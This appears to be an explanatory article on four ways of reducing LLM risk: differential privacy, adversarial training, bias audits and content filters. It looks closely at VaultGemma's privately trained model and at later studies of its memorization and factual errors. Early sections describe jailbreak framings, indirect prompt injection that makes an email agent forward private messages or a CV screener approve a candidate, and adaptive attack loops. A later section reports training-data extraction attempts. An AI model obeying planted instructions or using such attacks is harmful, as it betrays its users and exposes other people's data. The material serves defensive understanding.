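# Differential privacy, adversarial training, bias auditing and content filtering as mitigations for LLM risks

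## Four techniques and the risks they target

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and hiring software on LLMs, which carry several kinds of risk. Four techniques often appear together as ways to reduce these risks. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them. A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system treats or affects groups of people differently. A content filter is a classifier or rule that removes or blocks text in training data, prompts or outputs.

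These techniques act at different points in a model's life, so it helps to start with how developers make one.

### From raw text to a working product

Developers first gather training text from web crawls, code repositories, books and forums. This text includes private information, abuse, stereotypes and dangerous technical material alongside useful content. Content filtering can begin at this stage, by deleting documents before training starts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) warn in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that aggressive filtering can also remove minority dialects and specialized technical writing.

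Next, in pretraining, the training program runs an enormous number of passages through the model, compares each predicted token with the real one, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the real token more likely. The resulting base model writes fluently but has not been trained to answer helpfully or to refuse. Developers can apply DP during pretraining, usually with the DP-SGD algorithm, which caps each record's influence on an update and then adds random noise to obscure any single record's effect on the weights.

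Fine-tuning works the same way but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers train the base model on good answers that people have written. Many then ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Most of a chatbot's refusals come from this stage. Adversarial training usually happens here too, when the developer adds attacks to the training material, paired with the responses the model should have given. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own patient notes can also use DP-SGD, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the notes and not the pretraining text.

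Most products add other components to the model. A developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's message, and may connect the model to stored documents, a memory of past sessions, or tools such as email and a web browser. A model that calls tools repeatedly to complete a task is an agent. Content filters can act again at this stage, with one classifier screening the model's input and another screening its output. Most bias audits also happen at this stage. A job applicant is affected by the whole product's ranking, which also depends on its instructions and cut-off score, so testing the model alone can miss bias.

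### The four risks

**Leaked training data.** If a web crawl picks up a page with a woman's name, home address and telephone number, a stranger could later type her name and the start of the address into a chatbot and have the model complete the rest. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce training text, and extraction is getting it to do so. Rare strings and heavily duplicated ones are the most exposed. Extraction also gets easier the more the attacker already knows, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defenses from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A less obvious leak is membership inference, where the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training set. If the set consists of one clinic's patients, finding someone's record in it reveals that they were a patient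 there.

DP limits both kinds of leak. NIST describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The privacy budget, ε, sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. A second number, δ, is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. A person's protection also depends on the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. If the unit is a document and the woman's number appears in forty documents, she is protected far less than any single document is.

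The guarantee also covers only the training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a defense against memorization does not stop a retrieval component from giving users documents they have no right to see. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in LLMs, similarly distinguishes leaks of training data from leaks that arise when users, models and other software interact.

**Hostile input.** A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon might present the request as a scene in a novel, or write it in an encoding that the model can decode but that its safety training never covered. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document, email or web page that an agent reads and may obey. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an injected instruction that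 makes an email assistant forward the user's private messages to the attacker. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and any harm falls mostly on other people, while a prompt injection usually harms the user. Banning abusive accounts therefore helps somewhat against jailbreaks but very little against a poisoned web page.

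Prompt injection is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document all reach the model as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current defenses try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with authority that an outsider can trick it into misusing.

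Adversarial training can address both attacks. In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe how developers construct attacks meant to elicit harmful behavior, then train the model to resist them. Mathematically, the procedure pairs a search for the worst input with an opposing update that makes the model behave well on that input. Its weakness is that developers can train only against attacks they have managed to find or generate.

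**Unequal treatment of groups.** An LLM can treat groups unequally without anyone attacking it. For example, an LLM that an employer uses to score CVs may give different scores to two CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. The cause may be a pattern in the training text, or something in the product's instructions that happens to correlate with race or sex. A bias auditor can test for unequal treatment by submitting such matched pairs or by comparing selection rates across groups, for instance with an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group). The result applies only to the groups, task and measure the auditor chose, so a hiring tool that selects men and women at equal rates may still treat older applicants badly.

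**Harmful output.** A model's text can itself cause harm, such as a usable recipe for a toxin or abuse in reply to a teenager's ordinary question. Users can obtain harmful text with a jailbreak, or with a plain request if the model never learned to refuse, and a model may produce abuse that nobody requested. Content filters target harmful text whatever its cause. Simple filters match forbidden words, so users can evade them by changing the spelling, script or language. Better filters use a trained classifier that responds to meaning, but a classifier is itself a model, and attackers can search for inputs that it gets wrong.

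### What each technique changes

Differential privacy and adversarial training both change the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights also gets the protection.

Vassilev and colleagues list post-processing among the useful properties of DP, meaning that no later computation on the result of a DP algorithm weakens its guarantee. A developer can therefore fine-tune a DP-trained model on other data without weakening the guarantee for the original records. Adversarial training has no equivalent property. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that even well-meant fine-tuning for a new domain can erode a model's refusals, because the new training rewards doing the task and gives no weight to safety.

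Content filtering can be applied to the training data or to the inputs and outputs of a finished model. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, and therefore its weights. A filter around the finished model leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator can replace it without retraining the model when a new attack appears. However, this filter protects only the traffic that passes through it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) on their own machine can leave it out.

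A bias audit is a measurement, so calling it a "mitigation" is a little imprecise. It reduces harm only if someone acts on the result, whether by choice or because a law requires it. The employer might stop using the tool or the developer might retrain the model, but they might also ignore the report.

### Attack success, false refusals and utility

The standard measure of a defense against hostile input is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail why this rate is less reliable than it looks.

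Many published attack success rates count the harmful requests that succeed at least once in many tries, rather than the individual tries that succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the same attack on the same model has a 1% success rate with one try and about 63% with a hundred.

A judge, often another LLM, also has to decide whether each response counts as a successful attack. If a system's true attack success rate is 50%, and the judge recognizes 90% of the real successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. The same judge may make different errors on another system's responses. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of tries, used equally suitable requests and had a judge that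 was about equally reliable on both systems.

The choice of attack matters even more. Static attacks are prepared without regard to the defense, typically as a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models. Adaptive attacks are tuned against the particular defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the common pattern as a loop in which the attacker generates candidate prompts, scores the system's responses, keeps the most promising candidates and builds the next round from them. The attacker may be a person, a search program or a second LLM trained by reinforcement learning.

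A defense can stop every static attack and still fail against adaptive ones because the fixed list covers only a tiny part of what an attacker could write. For example, a filter that has learned the typical phrasing of known jailbreaks may block the whole list, giving an attack success rate of zero. An attacker who finds that one phrasing fails will try another, and each refusal gives them some information about what the filter blocks. They can keep adjusting after the defender has committed to a design. Nasr and colleagues therefore want defenses tested against attackers who know the design and have ample computing power, as is normal in computer security. That is a harsh standard, and a low success rate for static attacks is still worth having because many people only paste in prompts they found online, but it gives very little information about how the defense would perform against a determined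 attacker.

Unlike the other three techniques, DP limits leakage against every possible attack, including future ones, because the limit follows from how the training algorithm works. The guarantee weakens as ε grows. Small values of ε reduce accuracy so much that practitioners often accept large ones, and Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census release, which used ε = 19.61. They recommend also attacking the trained model to estimate how much it leaks in practice.

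These measures mean little unless testers also check whether the defense makes the model less useful. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A false refusal is a harmless request that the model or a filter declines, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a server. Utility is broader and covers how well the model does its ordinary work, which testers measure with benchmarks, user preference or factual accuracy. Testers need to check both false refusals and utility, because the noise in DP-SGD lowers utility without causing any refusals. Vassilev and colleagues advise evaluating a new defense on all the relevant qualities at once, since a gain in robustness may reduce accuracy or fairness.

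| Technique | Point of application | Risk targeted | Kind of assurance | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Leaked training data | Proof, as strong as ε, δ and the unit of privacy allow | Lower utility, more computation |
| Adversarial training | Mostly fine-tuning | Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection | Measured rate, for the attacks tested | False refusals, some loss of utility, retraining as new attacks appear |
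| Bias audit | Mostly the deployed system | Unequal treatment of groups | Finding, for the groups and task tested | Auditors' time and access to data; any remedy costs extra |
| Content filter | Training data, or prompts and outputs | Harmful output | Measured rate, for the text tested | Lost knowledge if applied to data; false refusals and extra computation if applied to prompts and outputs |

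## VaultGemma: a language model pretrained with differential privacy

VaultGemma is a language model with about 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025 as part of Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but used DP-SGD for the whole of pretraining. The privacy guarantee therefore covers the web pages, code and science articles the model learned from.

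Most earlier work applied DP only during fine-tuning. The VaultGemma Team (2025) argues in the model's technical report, *VaultGemma*, that this can create a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning does not erase what the base model has already memorized. A guarantee from pretraining also does not cover text that a developer adds later. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) confirmed this by planting test strings in VaultGemma's fine-tuning data and measuring their exposure.

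### What ε = 2 guarantees

The definition of DP compares two runs of the same training algorithm, one on a dataset D and the other on a dataset D′ that differs from it in a single record. Training involves random numbers, so each run could end in many different sets of weights. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible results,

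Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much more likely any result can be when a particular record is in the training data than when it is not. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, ε is at most 2, and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An attacker who has the weights may want to know whether a particular sequence was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the weights equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. Leaving δ aside, that ratio cannot exceed e², or about 7.4. An attacker who started at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) can therefore reach at most 7.4 to 1, or 88%. A starting belief of 10% can rise to at most 45%, and one of 1% to about 7%. These limits hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and already knows every other sequence in the dataset.

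The limit is strict by the standards of the field, even though it allows an increase from 50% to 88%. The 2020 US Census release, with ε = 19.61, allows a factor of more than 300 million.

The same inequality limits extraction. If a random ten-digit telephone number occurs in only one training sequence, a model trained without that sequence would output the number about once in 10 billion attempts. For VaultGemma, the chance is at most 7.4 times that probability, plus δ, or roughly one in 1.2 billion.

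The right size for δ depends on the size of the dataset. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so δ should be small enough that such an algorithm would publish few records. Cutting 13 trillion tokens into pieces of 1,024 gives about 12.7 billion sequences, of which this algorithm would publish 1.4 on average at VaultGemma's δ. That δ is close to one divided by the number of records, which is a common choice but not an especially cautious one. With DP-SGD, which does not publish records outright, an unlucky draw of noise would more likely let the attacker's odds rise somewhat beyond the factor of 7.4.

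### DP-SGD step by step

Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the gradient, a list of numbers giving the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's error, which the program computes for one batch of examples at a time. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise to this procedure. VaultGemma's training went through the first five of these steps 100,000 times:

1. The program draws a random batch. Under Poisson sampling, each sequence enters the batch independently with the same small probability. For VaultGemma this was about 1 in 24,500, giving an expected batch of 517,989 sequences.
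2. It computes a separate gradient for each sequence, where ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient g, taken as a vector, is longer than a cap C, the program shortens it to length C by multiplying it by C/‖g‖.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier, 0.614 for VaultGemma.
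5. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and updates the weights. Any standard optimizer will do here, since post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee.
6. A separate program, the privacy accountant, calculates the ε and δ that all the updates add up to.

Poisson sampling is awkward on specialized hardware because the batch size varies. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its TPU chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per update, so a batch could hold 524,288 sequences. The program padded smaller batches and would have trimmed larger ones. The expected batch size was about 1% below capacity, so trimming would almost never occur.

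Many developers avoid this problem by shuffling the dataset and cutting it into equal batches. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) write in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most practical implementations do this but report ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, although the provable guarantee for shuffling is weaker. The VaultGemma project also began with uniform batches but switched to Poisson sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise, according to Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025).

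Much of the privacy protection comes from random sampling. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise in the direction of one sequence's gradient is typically smaller than that sequence's maximum contribution. An attacker who saw a single update, and knew that the sequence was either in that batch or not in the dataset at all, could correctly guess which about four times in five. In actual training, however, each sequence is used in only about four of the 100,000 updates, and the attacker does not know which ones.

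The accountant combines these small leaks. For each result, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the record and its probability without it. Losses from successive steps add up, but adding the worst case for each of 100,000 steps would give a uselessly large ε. The VaultGemma Team used an accountant that tracks the whole probability distribution of the total loss, then finds an ε for which any excess over ε stays within the allowance δ. Developers usually choose ε and δ first, then solve for the smallest noise multiplier that achieves them.

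A single (ε, δ) pair does not fully describe the privacy protection. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which guided VaultGemma's design, compares configurations with different batch sizes but the same ε of 8 and δ of 10⁻⁸. Some had almost the same predicted accuracy but substantially different vulnerability to membership inference. The paper recommends reporting that vulnerability alongside the privacy budget.

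### Why the batch holds half a million sequences

The amount of noise in step 4 does not depend on how many gradients the program has added up, so a larger batch means less noise per example.

A larger batch increases the useful signal while the noise stays the same. With a clipping cap of 1, random noise with standard deviation 0.614 in each of a billion entries forms a vector about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,400, units long. A batch of 1,024 sequences can contribute a vector of length 1,024 at most, far shorter than the noise vector. VaultGemma's batch can in principle contribute up to 518,000. Real gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, so the useful signal is much smaller than this maximum, but it still grows with the batch.

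McKenna and colleagues summarize the effect with the noise-batch ratio, which is σ divided by the batch size. VaultGemma's ratio is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, it would be about 500 times larger. However, a larger batch also makes each sequence more likely to take part in a given update, so the privacy accounting requires a larger σ. Beyond some point, increasing the batch size brings almost no benefit unless the developer also accepts a larger ε or finds more data.

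*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) also found that training with DP works best with larger batches, using a much smaller model. Its language model, with 30 million weights, trained best with batches of 32 to 64 without DP and 1,024 to 4,096 with it.

Training with these batches takes a lot of computation. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, equivalent to roughly four passes through its dataset. That comes to about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. The VaultGemma Team shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens and used the computation this saved for larger batches.

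### Scaling laws under privacy noise

Trying many configurations at full size takes too much compute, so developers predict a larger model's loss (its average error in predicting tokens) using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs. For training without DP, a common rule derived from these laws is to use about 20 tokens per weight. McKenna and colleagues investigated what changes under DP.

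The researchers trained versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights. They trained each size for up to 128,000 steps, at 18 noise levels and with no noise. Their main simplifying assumption was that privacy affects learning almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio, because the added noise far outweighs the natural variation between batches. A privacy accountant can calculate this ratio for any privacy budget, dataset, batch size and number of steps without training anything. The researchers could therefore measure loss as a function of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio, then look up the expected loss for a huge number of hypothetical configurations.

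Their main results use interpolation between the measured points, but they also fitted an explicit formula:

L = E + A/P^α + B/n^β + C·s^γ/P^α′.

Here L is the loss, P the number of weights, n the number of examples processed, and s the rescaled noise-batch ratio. E, A, B and C are constants. The first three terms have the same form as in ordinary scaling laws. They represent the loss that no amount of training removes, the added loss from a small model, and the added loss from little training. The last term is the added loss from privacy. The rescaling is necessary because loss follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases, barely changing at first, then climbing steeply, then leveling off. The fitted value of α′ was −0.07, which means that the same noise raises loss slightly more in a larger model.

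The practical advice is to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than one would without DP. With 10²² operations of training compute, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without DP. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is typically 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight. VaultGemma's ratio, about 53,000, is well within that range.

McKenna and colleagues tested a configuration close to what non-private scaling laws would recommend, with 335 million weights and a batch size of 1,295, and found that it had very low utility at most privacy budgets. Configurations chosen with their own scaling laws for private training achieved similar privacy and utility to such baselines with between one-fifth and one-hundredth of the computation.

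More computation also eventually stops helping, unlike in non-private training at these scales. The table gives the predicted loss at that point, with the best model size in brackets. Lower loss is better.

| People in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 (5 million weights) | 4.62 (19 million) | 3.61 (17 million) |
| 10 million | 3.73 (17 million) | 2.81 (49 million) | 2.15 (70 million) |
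| 100 million | 2.26 (130 million) | 1.66 (330 million) | 1.32 (330 million) |

In these figures, collecting data from ten times as many people helps about as much as raising ε from 1 to 16. More computing power therefore cannot make up for a small private dataset. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could take data from a billion people, with ε around 10. VaultGemma achieved a smaller ε partly because its privacy guarantee applies to sequences rather than people, and it had billions of sequences.

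The laws have one unexplained weakness. When McKenna and colleagues held the noise-batch ratio fixed and varied the batch size, smaller batches sometimes gave lower loss, contrary to their assumption. They ruled out several causes, including a bug in their code, but did not find the real one. The effect seems to have mattered little for VaultGemma. Its developers refined the method by fitting the best learning rate separately for each configuration, and they predicted the final loss to within 1%.

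### Theoretical limits of DP-SGD

Since VaultGemma's release, theorists have asked how little noise DP-SGD can use before its guarantee becomes meaningless. Ertan and van Dijk consider a single pass through the data in M updates, with an attacker who sees every noisy update and knows everything about the dataset except whether it included one particular record. They prove that the attacker can do substantially better than guessing unless the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M).

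One pass through VaultGemma's data takes about 24,500 updates, which puts the floor for the noise multiplier at 0.22. Below that floor, an attacker could reduce both the false alarm rate and the miss rate to about 27% with shuffled batches or 36% with Poisson sampling, compared with 50% for random guessing. VaultGemma's noise multiplier is almost three times the floor, so the theorem does not undermine its guarantee. But the floor falls very slowly as datasets grow. Ertan and van Dijk calculate that even 5.8 billion examples in batches of 256 would lower it only to 0.17.

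They also trained models with noise exactly at the floor. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 43.4% with batches of 128, and from 79.5% to 61.9% with batches of 512. A news classifier with 136 million weights lost less accuracy, falling from 91.4% to 82.6% with batches of 128. Even this much noise gave little formal privacy. For the image classifier with the smaller batches, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25.

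These experiments used batches about a thousand times smaller than VaultGemma's, so the accuracy losses are weak evidence of what a well-funded developer could achieve. The proof also assumes an unusually well-informed attacker who sees the training updates, whereas someone who downloads VaultGemma sees only the final weights and not the 100,000 updates that produced them. Ertan and van Dijk accept this and attribute the limit to worst-case definitions of privacy, rather than treating it as proof that private learning is infeasible.

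A companion paper, *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026), derives an explicit guarantee for higher noise, under conditions that require σ to be at least √(3/ln M). In one example, 11.4 million records are spread over 1.14 million batches with σ = 1, and after a single pass an attacker does at most one percentage point better than guessing. This privacy is excellent, but each batch holds only about ten records, so the noise-batch ratio is around 0.1, more than 80,000 times VaultGemma's. A large language model trained this way would probably learn almost nothing.

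*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that when noise dominates the updates, its strength in each layer grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the strength of the clipped gradient stays roughly constant. Making a layer four times wider therefore halves its signal-to-noise ratio. This interferes with the usual practice of tuning the learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one. Wang and colleagues adjust the noise and clipping in the small model until its noise-to-signal ratio matches the large one's in every layer. Their method worked on models up to GPT-2. It reduces the computation needed for tuning, but a wider model still needs larger batches or a looser privacy budget to recover the lost signal.

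### The cost in utility

The VaultGemma Team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the version of GPT-2 that has 1.5 billion weights. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
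| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA | Reasoning about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

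Google describes VaultGemma's utility as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. This is roughly fair, but VaultGemma clearly trails GPT-2 on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is oddly high, above even Gemma 3 1B's, and may not be directly comparable.

VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B. On HellaSwag, where random guessing gives 25%, VaultGemma is 14 points above chance and Gemma 3 1B is 36 points above. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, plausibly because many trivia answers appear in only a few training sequences and DP limits how much the model can learn from any one sequence. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of DP, because Gemma 3 also has a newer architecture and training recipe. A Gemma 2 model of the same size, trained on the same data without DP, would have been a better control.

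VaultGemma also accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, and Google released it without fine-tuning it to follow instructions. It is a research model and a possible starting point for other private systems, but it is not close to replacing a current chatbot.

According to its model card, VaultGemma was, to Google's knowledge, the largest open language model pretrained with DP when it was released. No larger one appears to have followed by early December 2026. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. This alone is weak evidence that no larger one exists, since the study's other models were also small, but the scaling laws explain why a larger model would be expensive.

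### The developers' memorization test

Google's VaultGemma Team also tested whether the model would reproduce its training text. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about 1 million samples from across the training data and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the real continuation. They counted an identical continuation as exact memorization and one that differed by no more than 10% as approximate memorization.

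They detected neither kind of memorization in VaultGemma. Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had a detectable rate, though the rates had fallen with each generation as Google changed the architecture and training recipe. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so those later changes cannot explain its result.

The test found no memorization in a million samples, which is good evidence that it is rare but does not rule it out. If the samples were drawn at random from the training data, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million (with 95% confidence), or about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences. The test also used only one kind of prompt and did not single out repeated text, where the formal guarantee is weakest.

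### What counts as one record

VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual training sequences rather than whole documents or people. Before training, Google's software split long documents into several sequences of 1,024 tokens and packed short ones together. It also sampled documents from higher-quality sources more often, so a document could appear up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

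Applying the definition once for each record gives the protection for a group of records. Removing k copies one at a time multiplies the allowed ratio by e^ε at each step, so the combined ε is k times as large. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

| Copies | Combined ε | Largest increase in the odds | A 50% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
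| 2 | 4 | 55 times | 98.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 times | 99.8% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 99.9999% |

With seven copies of a text in the dataset, an attacker who initially put the chance of its being there at one in a million could raise that estimate to 55%. The allowance δ rises to about 1 in 48,000. For the random telephone number, the limit on the chance of a correct completion rises from one in 1.2 billion to about one in 7,000 per attempt, and the guarantee sets no limit for an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts. If forty sequences contained the number, the guarantee would not limit even a single attempt.

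These figures are upper bounds, and the real leakage from seven copies may be far smaller. But the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out much leakage, so protection for repeated text has to come from removing duplicates and testing.

Long documents have a similar problem even when no text is repeated. A 10,000-token medical history fills about ten sequences, so its combined ε is about 20. Shorter sequences let Google fit more examples into each batch, which diluted the noise, but they also reduced the amount of text protected as a unit.

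Some of this weakness is unavoidable in a useful model. According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. This lets it learn the capital of France, but DP cannot distinguish such a fact from a widely copied home address. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level DP, where one record is everything a person contributed, would be better where developers can match data to people. This is rarely possible with a web crawl, because nobody has a list of which pages mention whom.

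## Tests of what differentially private models still leak and get wrong

Google tested VaultGemma on samples from across its training data and found no memorization. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested the model on text that appears many times in the training data, which the differential privacy guarantee protects least.

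### Repeated passages in VaultGemma

The researchers started with 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile, where its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same 50. The set excludes repetitive passages and includes only those whose second half a model could produce from some prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained. The researchers gave each model the first half of each passage and compared its output with the second half.

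| Model | Exact match | Within 10% | Exact match in at least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma exactly completed about 30% fewer passages than Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 2 2B. With a 75-token continuation, its exact-completion rate fell to 4.3%, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

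This result is consistent with the guarantee, which covers one training sequence at a time. If five sequences contain the same passage, the guarantee lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for a single sequence. The result is also consistent with Google's finding of no memorization if such passages are rare in the training data. At a 7.6% success rate, 40 such passages among Google's million samples would have given about a 95% chance of at least one exact match.

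The 30% difference may not be due to DP alone. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's training mixture but has more than twice as many weights, and larger models tend to memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is close to VaultGemma in size but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also a weaker model, so it would complete fewer passages correctly even if none of the models had memorized anything. Because Google has not published the training data, outsiders cannot check how many copies of a passage it contains, if any.

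A correct completion isn't necessarily memorization either, since a good model can predict a standard license or a familiar list. But that is hard to square with one of the study's examples, in which VaultGemma completed a SHA-1 hash, an effectively random 40-character code, from its first half. If the split was even, the chance of guessing the remaining 20 characters was about 1 in 10²⁴, so VaultGemma has almost certainly memorized some repeated text.

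Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts asking for the phone number, email or billing address of someone with a common first name. Two answers contained details that they matched to real people through a web search. In one, VaultGemma gave the full name of a London council employee, with the correct employer and web address.

The 1% rate is very uncertain. Six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and the researchers always used the model's most likely output, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer. The two successes could therefore be one completion counted twice. A plausible name and employer may also match a real person by chance, and the researchers say this is "not calibrated evidence of memorization".

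### Factual errors

DP also makes it harder for a model to learn facts that aren't private. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by fine-tuning GPT-J 6B, an older open model trained on the Pile. They used 124 Wikipedia articles on AI and 231 on science that appeared after the model's data cutoff, and added 20,000 other articles because DP training needs large batches.

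The model then wrote articles from the titles alone. Llama 3.1 8B split each article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The scores below are the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Version of GPT-J 6B | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on older articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the new articles, no DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
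| The same with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| The same with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

DP lowered the scores by only 2.5 to 6.1 points, but that was more than half of the model's small gain from the new articles. On AI topics without DP, the new articles added 7.4 points over fine-tuning on older articles alone. That gain shrank to 3.5 points at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8. On science topics, it fell from 3.5 points to about 1 at either ε.

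All four drops are statistically significant if each generated article counts as a separate observation. That probably overstates the evidence, because articles on the same topic are not independent. When the researchers compared one article per topic, every drop except the one for AI topics at ε = 16 remained significant.

Five computer science graduate students also rated claims on 30 AI topics, comparing the model trained without DP with the one at ε = 16. On the 15 topics where both models had scored at least 50%, the average truth rating fell from 0.51 to 0.43 with DP, and the share of claims supported by the source fell from 0.54 to 0.32. On the other 15 topics, the truth rating was about equally low without DP (0.18) and with it (0.17), while support fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The sample is small, but the human ratings are a useful check because the automatic judge often disagreed with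 people about whether the source supported a claim.

VaultGemma had a similar problem. It scored 43.2 on the AI articles and 39.5 on the science articles, while Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9 and 50.4, and Gemma 2 2B scored 49.4 and 50.3. Neither Gemma model is a perfect control, since Gemma 3 1B has different training data and Gemma 2 2B is larger. But VaultGemma trails both by similar margins, so DP is the most likely cause. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored about the same as the largest GPT-2 (39.1), which OpenAI released in 2019, before any of these articles existed.

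Ramesh and colleagues suggest that DP causes errors by spreading the model's probability over more possible next tokens. They counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability at each step and found that the DP models needed more, especially at ε = 8. For example, a model may spread its probability for a product's release date over several years and then output a wrong one instead of leaving out the date.

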